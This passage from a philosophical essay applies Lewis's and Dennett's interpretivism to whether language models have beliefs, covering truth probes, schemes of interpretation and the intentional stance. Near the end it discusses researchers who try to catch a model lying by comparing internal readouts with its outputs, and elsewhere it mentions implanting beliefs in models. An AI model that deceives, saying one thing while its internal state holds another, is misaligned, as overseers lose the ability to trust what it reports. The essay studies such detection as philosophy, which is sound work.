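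Lewis uses "behavior" to mean raw behavior, such as bodily movements. The movement of Karl's fingers along a certain path counts, but his signing a check does not, because calling it that already ascribes an intention to him. Lewis allows that one could restate the principle for actions such as signing a check. For a language model, the raw behavior is the production of certain tokens. Describing it as answering, joking or lying already interprets it.

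*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends Lewis against what Elliott regards as common misreadings. Elliott argues that Lewis never meant his subject, Karl, to be a perfect calculator, though expected utility can make him look like one. Everyday psychology predicts that people will be rational enough for us to make sense of them, and Lewis thought an interpretation could go wrong by making Karl too rational.

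### Three ways to solve the problem

Lewis compares three methods of applying the principles. One, modeled on Davidson's procedure, starts with the sentences Karl believes to be true, works out what they mean and what he believes at the same time, and adds his desires near the end. Lewis doubts that this method is adequate because it puts too much weight on language as the way people express beliefs. It neglects both language as a social practice and what Karl's other conduct reveals about his beliefs.

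The method Lewis prefers works in roughly the opposite order. The interpreter first settles Karl's beliefs and desires by applying Charity and Rationalization to his whole life, treating his speech as more movement to explain. She then works out what his words mean. If neither order succeeds, she can try complete interpretations of everything at once and see which ones fit. This would be hopeless in practice, but an all-knowing interpreter could do it.

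Lewis's preferred order suits Karl because the interpreter can also learn from what he does, such as catching buses and eating eels. It is awkward for a chatbot, which does little besides produce strings. The interpreter would have to explain why it produces certain strings before she knew what any string meant.

### Where the inside comes in

P includes the facts about every neuron in Karl's head, but none of the six principles refers to neurons. Charity uses the evidence that has reached him, Rationalization uses his movements, and Manifestation uses his dispositions to speak. If Karl's brain were replaced with a different mechanism that would respond to everything in the same way, the principles would favor the same interpretations. The inner facts matter only because they determine what Karl would do. By this standard, the two language models described earlier, one with a compact internal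 state for Paris being the capital and one without, have the same belief.

Lewis later thought he had gone wrong here. Elliott quotes a 1991 letter in which Lewis calls the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". In 1994 Lewis explained that the paper had begun as a conversation with Davidson and that he had conceded too much as common ground.

In his later *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes a behaviorist who ascribes to a person whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of how the person is disposed to act. Lewis agrees that making sense of action is what matters, but he applies the test to a state inside the person. An inner state counts as a system of beliefs and desires if those attitudes best make sense of the behavior the state typically causes. On this view, beliefs are real inner causes, and their effects determine what they are about.

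Elliott reconstructs the test from Lewis's other papers. A state counts as a certain combination of probabilities and desires only if people in that state would act on that combination, with the probabilities updated, after any evidence they might receive. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he never meets one, because his state would make him run if he did. The test also helps tell a confident Karl from a desperate one. If the bus pulled up, the confident Karl would get on, while the desperate one would probably ask the driver where it was going. Researchers can try this with a language model, since they can save its state partway through a conversation and continue from there as many times as they like with different inputs.

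Whether this is still interpretivism depends on the definition. Elliott calls it a myth that Lewis was an interpretivist, where interpretivism is the view that belief consists in patterns of behavior in response to evidence. But Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, wrote that to have a belief is to be assigned it by the best scheme of interpretation for one's kind. This fits the definition of interpretivism given at the start, with inner states among the things to interpret.

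On Lewis's view, what someone believes also depends less on their past than it does on Davidson's. Lewis's example is Pierre, who has heard of a city called "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If the city he had heard called "Londres" had been Bristol, we would say that he thought Bristol was pretty. But Lewis's interpretation would assign him the same belief in both cases, because it concerns the belief in his head that guides what he does. Davidson denied that a computer with no experience of dogs could mean dog by "dog". On Lewis's account, a model trained only on text could at least have beliefs about whatever people call "dogs".

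### The calculator that goes wrong

In postscripts to the 1974 paper, published in 1983, Lewis corrected it in another way. He had asked for the best interpretation of Karl alone. But Karl is a human being, and he might believe himself a fool even though the best interpretation of him alone would not include that belief. He has that belief if he is in a state that, in human beings generally, is the belief that one is a fool.

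Lewis compares this with a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state of the 58C counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in the working of 58Cs. A calculator that leaves the factory defective might still go into the same hardware state, but there the state has the wrong effects. Someone looking at that machine alone would have no reason to interpret the state as that number in that register. Lewis thinks the defective calculator still has 6099241494 in register 17.

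To cover such cases, he replaces the interpretation of one person with a scheme of interpretation, a rule that assigns attitudes to every member of a kind as a function of their total physical state at the moment. The best scheme is the one that best satisfies the constraining principles overall, across all members, at all times, and in some situations that never arise. Karl's beliefs are whatever that scheme assigns to him, even if it satisfies the principles poorly in his case. Lewis adds, in parentheses, that a scheme should probably assign attitudes by identifying them with partial physical states. Behavior across the kind then determines which state is which belief, and Karl's inner state determines what he believes now, regardless of what he is doing.

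Lewis presents this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can occasionally misfire and the intuition that Karl's beliefs should not depend on what goes on in other people. Misfires are possible, but they have to be rare, or the state would not have its typical role. The state Karl is in belongs to him alone, but what makes it a belief that he is a fool depends partly on others of his kind.

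How small a "partial" state can be is less clear. Lewis took the whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content, and left open whether it divides into pieces with contents of their own. We can't tell from everyday psychology how it divides. A truth probe, however, is meant to find a separate state for each sentence. Lewis's account implies that a believer has some total state that plays the role of its whole outlook, but it doesn't guarantee that any part of that state is the belief about Paris, so a researcher would have to find out whether one is.

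### A scheme fitted to a neural network

Lewis did not apply his approach to neural networks, but it is easy to see how one could. One could put a language model in 10,000 situations in which the capital of France matters, such as asking it outright, having it plan a state visit, or having it mark a pupil's geography homework. One would record its inputs, internal states and outputs, then look for the assignment of beliefs and desires, as a function of the internal state, that makes the best sense of the outputs overall.

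Suppose a model is in the same internal state, a high value along some direction in a middle layer, in every case, and in all but a handful it acts as if it believes Paris is the capital of France. Suppose also that the behavior stops when researchers remove the state. By Lewis's standard, the state has a good claim to be the belief. In one conversation, after a garbled prompt, the model is in this state but sends the visiting president to Lyon. The best interpretation of that conversation alone might be that the model believes Lyon is the capital. But the best scheme for the model as a whole implies that it believes Paris is the capital and that something went wrong on the way to the output, as in the defective calculator.

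Lewis's interpretivism thus lets us attribute a belief based on internal states even when current behavior suggests otherwise, on two conditions. The state must cause the behavior, not merely correlate with it, because Lewis's roles are causal. The scheme that matches states to beliefs must also come from interpretation. Charity gives some support to the assumption behind the truth probes described earlier, that a model believes the truth on plain matters. But Rationalization plays no part in training such a probe, which ignores what the model wants or does.

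Most gaps between belief and words are not malfunctions. If a user asks for a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, the model's talk of Lyon makes sense given a belief that the capital is Paris and a desire to do what the user asked. Lewis also allowed for a resolute deceiver, who will always act as if his mental states were other than they are, and for a completely paralyzed person with a rich mental life. But he thought that stories about states that habitually break the rules of everyday psychology stop making sense at some point, because the states no longer deserve names like "belief" and "desire".

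Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* uses six imaginary mice to illustrate a difficulty raised by the defective calculator. Each mouse has five neurons, of type a or type b, and behaves in an a-like or a b-like way. A theory of mouse psychology has two mental states, A, which typically causes a-like behavior, and B, which typically causes b-like behavior. "Typically" allows one exception in each group.

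| Mouse | Type-a neurons | Behavior | State, first grouping | State, second grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a-like | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | a-like | A | A |
| 3 | 3 | a-like | A | B |
| 4 | 2 | b-like | B | B |
| 5 | 1 | b-like | B | B |
| 6 | 0 | b-like | B | A |

The first grouping has no exceptions. In the second, mouse 3 and mouse 6 are exceptions, but the theory still holds because each group has only one. Other groupings make exceptions of each of the remaining mice. So it is indeterminate what state any particular mouse is in, even though the theory holds for mice in general. Elliott argues that with billions of people instead of six mice, one more exception makes no difference, and Lewis's account threatens to leave everybody's beliefs indeterminate. He offers this as a reason to repair the account rather than abandon it.

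The same problem arises for the network. One scheme identifies the belief about Paris with a high value along the direction. A rival does the same except in the garbled conversation. Both fit nearly all of the 10,000 cases, but they differ on the garbled one. Elliott considers preferring the scheme with the fewest exceptions. That would select the rival, and it would also mean that the defective calculator doesn't have the number in its register. In general, it would leave Karl with only the beliefs he would have if we interpreted him alone, which Lewis wanted to avoid. The alternative is to prefer schemes that use simpler or more natural inner states, which favors the plain direction. So reading the network as Lewis read the calculator requires some reason beyond fit with behavior to prefer one description of its insides to another.

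### What kind of thing is a language model?

A scheme covers a kind, so applying one to Karl requires deciding what his kind is. Lewis had faced this problem in a paper on pain, where he imagined a madman whose pain has strange causes and effects and a Martian whose pain is a different physical state from ours. A blog post, *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), lists his four criteria for choosing the right population. It might be us, since "pain" is our word, or one to which the subject belongs, or one in which the subject is not exceptional, or a natural kind such as a species. For an ordinary person, all four criteria pick out the same population.

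Comparing a language model with human beings helps little, since its inner states are not human ones. The other criteria leave several candidates for its kind. The kind might be one set of weights with all its running copies, a family of models that a company has built in the same way, or all transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

If a scheme identifies beliefs with partial physical states, members of the same kind must share physical states. Copies of one set of weights do, but separately trained models generally don't. The 500th number in one model's activations may be unrelated to the 500th number in another's. Lewis raised a similar possibility in a footnote. If people turned out to differ vastly in their hardware, unlike 58Cs, Karl's kind might include only Karl and versions of him in other possible circumstances. This suggests that a model's kind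 is usually its own set of weights. A probe trained on one model would then show nothing directly about another's beliefs, much as Lewis thought that human pain might be one thing and Martian pain another.

However, one should not give up on larger kinds too soon. Lewis imagines two mechanical calculators of the same design that store the number to be carried in different registers, depending on the position of a switch. He says it would be a mistake to conclude that carrying is a different state in each, since in both it is a state of whichever register the switch selects. Two models might likewise store facts in different places and still share a state under a more abstract description.

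Even the smallest kind, a single set of weights, allows us to attribute some beliefs that conflict with behavior. The same weights are used in many conversations, and a scheme fitted to all of them can still classify one conversation as abnormal. But it could not do so for a model that is abnormal in every conversation. Suppose a developer trains a copy of a model further until it denies in every setting that Paris is the capital of France, while the old internal state still appears whenever France comes up. If the kind includes the original model, the copy may still believe that Paris is the capital, just as the defective calculator still has its number. If the kind is only the copy's own weights, the state no longer has the role of that belief, and the copy doesn't believe it.

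Lewis thought his criteria could not settle every hard case. Where different choices of kind lead to conflicting schemes, Karl's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate. Lewis suggested that we may then credit Karl with only the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, "more daringly", with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. On the first option, the altered copy has no belief about Paris, because the schemes agree on none. On the second, it has the belief, along with whatever conflicting one the narrower scheme assigns.

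Counting a model's running copies won't settle what is normal, either. Elliott imagines that Lennie, George, Crooks and Slim are the only people ever to be in a certain mental state, and that one physical state plays that mental state's role in all of them except Slim, who has always been odd. Then a scientist makes a dozen clones of Slim on a remote island. The physical state no longer plays the role in most cases, but it would be absurd if this changed Lennie's mental state. Similarly, a model's beliefs shouldn't change because somebody starts a million copies of it with a garbled prompt.

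This is one reason to count possible members of the kind as well as actual ones, as Lewis did. Ordinary life gives a rough idea of normal circumstances for people, but a language model can be given any string of tokens, and most of those are gibberish. A researcher who fits a scheme has to decide which inputs count as normal, and that decision will affect which outputs count as malfunctions.

### Does the ban on esoteric science exclude probes?

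Lewis required the theory that defines belief to be one that people already share. He wrote in *Radical Interpretation* that it must exclude scientific findings that go beyond common sense, "on pain of changing the subject". He allowed decision theory because he took it to be a tidy statement of what everybody already accepts about choice. Hardly anyone has heard of directions in activation space, so this requirement may seem to rule out probes altogether.

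The ban applies only to the constraints. A researcher may not add to the six principles a claim that beliefs sit in the middle layers of a network, or define belief as whatever a truth probe detects, because she would then be studying something else under the same name. But the activations themselves belong to P, which includes all the physical facts.

Probes can also help with a step that Lewis assigned to science. In *Reduction of Mind* he argues that analysis of our ordinary concept of a mental state shows that the state is whatever occupies a certain causal role. Science shows that a certain physical state occupies that role, so the mental state is that physical state. Lewis says that the occupant might have been a pattern of currents on a silicon chip, or even the jangling of a huge assemblage of beer cans, and that only investigation could show which it is. A probe, together with interventions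 that test what the state does, is a reasonable way to look for the occupant in a neural network.

The search depends on the role being clear enough. Everyday psychology developed among people who have one body and one conversation at a time, and Elliott notes that Lewis expected it to leave unusual cases undecided. Suppose two conversations run on the same weights, and one user is told that a bridge is safe while the other is told that it is not. Common sense may not settle whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Under Lewis's ban, researchers cannot use discoveries about activations to fill that gap in the definition.

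## Dennett: the intentional stance, and beliefs with nothing inside to read

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who taught at Tufts University, wanted to know why ascribing beliefs to people predicts what they do so well. If you throw a brick at a man who sees it coming, you can predict that he will duck. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett took beliefs to be parts of a pattern in behavior that makes such predictions possible. Lewis came to think of a system of beliefs as an inner state with the right effects, but on Dennett's view the pattern can exist even if no separate item inside the person corresponds to each belief.

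### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, one assumes it will do what it was built to do, so one can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

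DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026) quotes Dennett's instructions for the intentional stance. The predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. People do this with chess computers. Someone who knows nothing about the program can still ask which moves a good player who wanted to win would make. Dennett says in *Real Patterns* (1991) that this can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave about three out of 30.

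*Real Patterns* applies all three stances to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off, and one rule fixes its state at the next tick. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three on will be on, and every other cell will be off. Suppose only three cells are on, in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two neighbors on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again. Anyone who applies the rule cell by cell has adopted the physical stance, and its predictions are never wrong in this world.

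A five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and another shape, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who predicts that an eater will consume a glider has adopted the design stance. This is much quicker than calculating every cell, but the prediction can fail if stray debris gets in the way. Gliders and eaters can also be parts of a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would cover about ten trillion cells. Predicting the machine's next chess move from the physical stance would require calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realizes that the machine is playing chess can look for White's best move instead.

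In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett defines a believer as any system whose behavior one can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. The definition sounds circular, since the predictor has to ascribe beliefs in order to predict. In *Brainstorms* (1981), a collection of his earlier essays, Dennett admits that a formula of this kind looks like defining a horse as any animal to which the word "horse" truly applies. He answers that it becomes informative once there is a systematic way to make the ascriptions. For example, two computers made of different materials can be in the same logical state, and what they share is a scheme of description that fits both and predicts what both will do. Similarly, a grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all show ten o'clock, and nobody expects them to share a physical feature.

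### Why a noisy pattern can be real

Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity to answer the suspicion that, if beliefs are parts of a pattern that helps us predict, they are only useful fictions. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He contrasts it with the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

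Dennett uses data compression to say when a pattern is real. He had a program print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row had ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which made five black bars. The program also reversed some of the dots at random, from 1 percent in the cleanest picture to 50 percent in the worst.

One way to transmit a picture is to give the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes or no). Another is to describe the bars and then list the dots that break the pattern. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one. Information theory makes the comparison exact. If a share p of the dots is wrong, then on average the list of exceptions takes at least 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits, which gives these values:

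| Share of dots reversed | Expected wrong dots | Shortest list of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 422 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 730 bits |
| 33% | 297 | 823 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 900 bits |

The description of the bars adds a little to each total. Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, mentioning the bars saves space, so by this test the bars are really there. When half the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars saves no space, so the pattern is gone.

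People's conduct is noisy in a similar way. They forget things, misspeak and act against their own interests when they are tired. On Dennett's view, the pattern of belief is real as long as it still makes prediction much easier and the predictions are much more accurate than chance. It exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. If someone rewrote the 900 dots as a string of digits in another notation, the bars would still be there, though we would probably see only gibberish. Dennett therefore calls himself a mild realist about belief.

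The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones goes by the bars alone and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If each bet wins or loses one dollar, Jones gains 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 dollars per bet on average, and Brown gains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, he makes 1.02 dollars on average to Brown's 0.90. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can point to his winnings, and Dennett thinks there may be no ground for saying that one of them is right and the other wrong.

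Applied to belief, this is a form of indeterminacy. Two interpreters could ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict equally well, and no further fact would show which of them was right. The betting story makes this too easy to accept, because Jones's and Brown's accounts are compatible. Each allows for his own errors, and Brown's pattern is Jones's with an addition. Dennett had already discussed a case in the 1970s in which two interpreters contradict each other about whether a man thinks his son can paint.

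### Sam the art critic and the code in his brain

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, describes a respected art critic named Sam who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and want to help his son, or love may have blinded him into thinking that they are good. He will act the same way in either case, because if he knows, he will never admit it. Most people feel that Sam must really have one belief or the other, and that a scientist could in principle find it in his brain. The scientist would record which brain states go with the beliefs that Sam shows openly, use these pairs as a Rosetta Stone, and extrapolate to what he believes about the paintings.

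Truth probes for language models follow much the same plan, but they use simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, in place of the beliefs that Sam shows openly.

Dennett found the idea of "brain writing" tempting but suspected that it was incoherent, though he said that he had no proof. He set out six conditions that any genuine brain writing would have to meet:

| Condition | Reason for it |
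|---|---|
| A finite vocabulary and a grammar generate the inscriptions | Otherwise nobody could extrapolate from known beliefs to hidden ones |
| Different inscriptions differ physically | Otherwise no physical test could tell them apart |
| A detector could pick up the differences | If they are too diffuse, the writing is illegible |
| The deciphered sentences fit the person's known beliefs and life | A store full of unlikely beliefs is not that person's belief store |
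| Some mechanism reads the writing and influences action | Otherwise the writing does no work |
| The deciphered sentences are mostly consistent | A translation that yields "My brother is an only child" is probably wrong |

The fourth and fifth conditions matter most for probes. A scientist might find a code in the brain that gave exact information about the tension of the eye muscles, but it would not reveal the person's beliefs, since people ordinarily have no beliefs about their eye muscles. Dennett also mentions a code in the locust's nervous system that carries accurate information about the position of its wings. When experimenters replaced the signal with random input, the locust flew just as well, so it apparently made no use of the information.

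The first condition can fail even in a system that carries plenty of information. A row of nine light bulbs has 512 patterns of lit and unlit bulbs, enough to stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who knows binary can read patterns he has never seen. If somebody assigns the numbers at random, the bulbs carry the information just as well, but a codebreaker who has matched 400 patterns to their numbers still can't read the other 112. Dennett could not see why the brain would need a systematic code like binary.

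He also argued that a brain could not contain a sentence for every belief. Most people believe that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not oily, that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, and endlessly many similar things. So the brain would have to store a core of sentences and derive the rest as needed. But deriving them requires information about which stored sentences are relevant and what follows from what. If the brain stored this information as sentences too, it would need a further mechanism to use them, and so on without end. At least some of our information must therefore be present in another form. This argument rules out only the claim that all information is stored as sentences, and a representationalist can accept it by limiting inner sentences to the core.

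Dennett was more hopeful about reading judgments, the thoughts we have one at a time, since a finite mechanism could record each one as it occurs. But he denied that reading someone's judgments would reveal the person's beliefs, because a sincere judgment can be self-deceived. Suppose a scientist deciphers Sam's dying thought, that he has at least fathered a great artist. Sam may still have believed that his child was not a great artist. If Chalmers is right that activations encode occurrent attitudes, a probe that reads activations has the same limitation.

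If both accounts explain and predict everything Sam does equally well, Dennett sees no reason to be sure that Sam determinately had one belief or the other. Few real cases will be so evenly balanced. Sam's total behavior includes what he would do if he had to save one painting from a fire, or could bet anonymously on what a stranger would pay for his son's work, and such tests would often show whether he was loyal or blinded. But if both accounts predicted the same result on every possible test, a representationalist would still expect a fact in Sam's head to settle which belief he had, and Dennett would not.

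### A brother in Cleveland

Someone who can read a language can usually write it, so Dennett asks whether his brain scientist could insert a belief. The scientist wants Tom, who has no siblings, to believe "I have an older brother living in Cleveland", and may do as much delicate rewiring as he likes. Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

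If the rewiring has left Tom's reason intact, he will be puzzled by what he has just said and take it back. If it hasn't, he may say that he is an only child and has an older brother living in Cleveland. Dennett thinks the scientist has failed to insert a belief in either case. He concludes only that inserting one belief means inserting many others that fit with it, such as a name for the brother, shared memories and a reason he never calls, not that nobody could ever do it. In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, a later talk in which the scientist is a surgeon, Dennett says a belief must be "secured to a lot of other beliefs".

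Dennett mentions a third possible outcome, which Joan Straumanis suggested to him based on some experimental evidence. Tom might unconsciously invent the missing details to protect the inserted sentence, as an oyster coats a grain of sand. Tom's mind would then have turned the scientist's one sentence into a belief.

Isolated sentences do stick in people's heads, as Dennett shows with an example of his own. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads aloud that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the line and would have answered "Berditchev" if offered a thousand dollars to name the place, but he did not count it among his beliefs. Asking him only where Balzac was married would not have distinguished this from belief. For the same reason, researchers who try to implant beliefs in language models have to test much more than whether the model repeats the implanted sentence.

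The Cleveland story supports holism, but it does not show that beliefs have no inner bearers. A representationalist also thinks an inner state must play the role of belief to count as one, and can say that the inserted sentence did not become a belief because nothing in Tom's mind was ready to use it.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example of a belief with nothing inside to read comes from "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of a book by Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to a sentence in an inner code, often called the language of thought. Dennett had heard the designer of one chess program criticize a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for prediction, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program represented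 many things explicitly, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from how its processes worked together.

Suppose a chess program gives points for every square its pieces can reach and subtracts none for exposing the queen. The queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out early. A probe might learn to predict this habit from the program's internal states, but it would not have found an explicit representation of it. An engineer who read the scoring rules could also foresee the habit. So facts about a system's internals can be good evidence for ascribing a belief to it, even when no internal item corresponds to that belief, because they help predict what the system will do.

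Dennett accepts that the only satisfactory theories of human behavior will give inner representations a role, and that they may prove necessary for any thinking. If our brains were as uniform as jelly, he says, we could not think. But he denies that a belief must have a matching inscription. An inner state has its content because of its function in the whole system, and different structures can perform the same function. He imagines a robot, Ruth, whose processes copy those of a woman named Mary, and a second robot, Sally, whose program computes differently but gives the same outputs. On his account, both robots believe whatever Mary believes, though only Ruth is a good model of how Mary's mind works.

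Fodor objected to defining beliefs by dispositions. He joked that for enough money he would stand on his head whenever someone said "chair", but that disposition would have nothing to do with knowing what "chair" means. Dennett replied that a computer program is a very complicated set of dispositions, so anyone who hopes to explain the mind with computer models, as Fodor did, relies on dispositions too.

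*Real Patterns* describes how Fodor would explain the success of everyday psychology. On his account, a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form, and we observe that pattern partly obscured by noise from various sources. The six pictures were made this way, and anyone who inspected the program behind them would find that it draws perfect bars and then adds noise. If belief is like that, a good enough instrument could read the clean pattern in the brain.

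Dennett agrees that scientific data often have this kind of explanation but denies that they must. Order can also result from many small processes that selection has shaped. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird contains no statement of them. In the same way, hamsters might make choices that fit the rules of probability without formulas in their heads.

A defender of Fodor can reply that the chess program's tendency to move its queen early is more like a policy or habit than a belief that takes part in reasoning. When Kai recalls the fact about garden snails and mentions it, a thought seems to occur at a particular moment and cause the remark, and it is hard to see how it could do so unless something in Kai's head carried it. This reply is fairly strong for thoughts of that kind but weaker for standing beliefs, such as that salt is not oily, which the believer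 may never have thought about.

Neither argument settles whether a given language model has a compact inner state for Paris being the capital of France. Training is a kind of selection, since it adjusts a model's weights to improve its output, and it could produce the right answers with or without such a state. Only experiments can show whether the model has one, and Dennett's account is compatible with either result. If researchers found the compact state that Fodor expected, Dennett could accept that it explains the model's behavior and still say that the model counts as having the belief because of how it behaves.

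### Who was Marion Starlight?

Language models have a wider range of behavior than chess programs and can answer questions on almost any subject. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald use interpretivism to argue that there is evidence these models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism, is that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own.

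Lederman and Mahowald first argue that a model's sentences, even new ones, can inherit their meaning from its training text. The word "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet in a similar way, because the copy traces back to an author who meant him. Names that the model makes up are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticized the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the name could not have inherited that reference.

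On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone. Lederman and Mahowald look for a human being who could have supplied the intention, and reject each candidate:

- The people whose feedback shaped the model, because a model without that training could probably do the task about as well.
- The developers, because another team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
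- The person who wrote the prompt, because a random generator might produce the same prompt by chance.
- The reader, because a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and came only on nights before rain would inform its hearers without referring to anything.

The problem disappears if the model itself had the intention. Interpretivism makes this easy to accept, because it requires only that the hypothesis explain the model's behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald judge an explanation by its accuracy, the range of circumstances it covers, and how easily one can derive predictions from it. The idea that an apple falls because it wants to is easy to apply but predicts nothing, since we have no other way to know when the apple wants to fall. By contrast, if a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the hypothesis that the model believes this lets us predict that it will describe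 Lu as teaching students, holding office hours and reading French. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. A model that gave wildly inconsistent answers to every question would have no beliefs.

The argument from invented names is suggestive but not conclusive. A bibliotechnist can say that "Marion Starlight" only appears to refer to someone, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this reply. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a model has some attitudes, but not which ones or where to probe for them.

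They also expect that progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, won't undermine the case. They argue that its explanations are too unwieldy to replace talk of beliefs, just as neuroscience hasn't replaced it for people. This is less obvious for truth probes, which take very little arithmetic to apply. But we can use a probe's label, "true" or "false", to predict what the model will do only if we assume that the model tends to act on what it believes, and that assumption is already an interpretation.

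### Quasi-beliefs, and the charge of seeing minds everywhere

Chalmers proposed quasi-interpretivism in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) for people who hesitate to say that language models literally believe things. On this view, a system has a quasi-belief if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as having the belief, which is the interpretivist's test for belief itself. Roughly, the interpretation has to make sense of the system's behavior and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. A quasi-belief may or may not be a genuine belief, and having one does not imply consciousness. Chalmers thinks that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires can still explain much of the behavior that beliefs and desires are used to explain.

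To quasi-believe something is just to be interpretable, from one's behavior, as believing it. The objection to reading beliefs from internal states therefore holds by definition for quasi-belief. Quasi-interpretivism takes no position on what more genuine belief requires, so it leaves open whether a probe could detect genuine belief. A researcher who says that a model privately believes something that none of its possible behavior would show has to mean more than quasi-belief.

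DeVita thinks that interpretivism ascribes mental states far too freely. From the intentional stance, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the apartment. He thinks that at least the second description is not "tracking reality". In his view, words like "believe" and "know" suggest the kinds of states that living things have, and language models lack the brains and motives behind those states. He argues that people evolved to read the minds of creatures like themselves, so they mistakenly attribute mental states to fluent chatbots. He also objects to quasi-beliefs, because they give explanations that are "psychological in name only" and could lead researchers to miss computational states unlike anything in human psychology.

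An interpretivist can accept the point about misfiring. Lederman and Mahowald say that people could be wrong to credit ELIZA, an early chatbot with simple scripted replies, with beliefs, because a description of its program explains its behavior better. The vacuum cleaner may fail the same test, since the design stance seems to predict its behavior about as well. Language models are a harder case, since nobody has an equally convenient alternative to the intentional stance. Anyone who says that attributing beliefs to them still doesn't match reality assumes that the reality of belief lies in something other than the pattern, which Dennett denies. DeVita gives reasons for caution about the words, especially in public discussion, but no independent argument against Dennett on that point.

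DeVita's own proposal, which he calls cognitive graphing, describes a model's states without psychological words. In a K-state, which is meant to resemble knowledge, a question leads the system to relevant information from its training, and the system gives a matching answer. A B-state, which resembles belief, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state, which resembles desire, ranks the possible answers by how well they serve a goal. If asked what color the sky is, a system in a K-state answers that it is blue, while a system in a B-state might give several shades of blue with a probability for each.

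DeVita only sketches the scheme and leaves experimenters to connect these states with what happens inside real models. Until someone does, the best evidence that a model is in a K-state is that it answers correctly, and an interpretivist would start from the same evidence. A search engine that found the right answer would seem to be in a K-state too, so DeVita avoids the word "knowledge", but the new terms may apply at least as widely.

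## The argument that a readout cannot be independent evidence of belief

Researchers who want to catch a language model lying often look for its beliefs among its internal states and then check whether its output agrees with them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this strategy and quotes an early paper in which Azaria and Mitchell set out to extract a model's "internal belief". The strategy needs a readout that can correct what the model says. Anyone who follows Davidson or Dennett has an argument that no readout can do this on its own authority:

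1. The best interpretation of a system's total behavior determines what the system believes.
2. An internal readout reports an inner state, not that pattern of behavior.
3. Researchers trust a readout only because it agrees with beliefs that somebody has already ascribed by interpretation.
4. So a readout has no authority of its own about what the system believes, and it must answer to behavior.

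The conclusion denies that a readout is independent evidence of belief, but "independent" can mean three things:

- **New information.** The readout tells a researcher something that the behavior observed so far does not.
- **Separate credentials.** The reasons for trusting the readout do not come from interpretation.
- **Power to overrule.** The readout can be right about what the system believes even when the best interpretation of its total behavior is against it.

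The argument makes a good case that we have no independent reason to trust readouts as evidence of belief, and premise 1 alone is enough to show that they can't override other evidence. But the argument doesn't show that readouts provide no new information.

### Does total behavior determine belief?

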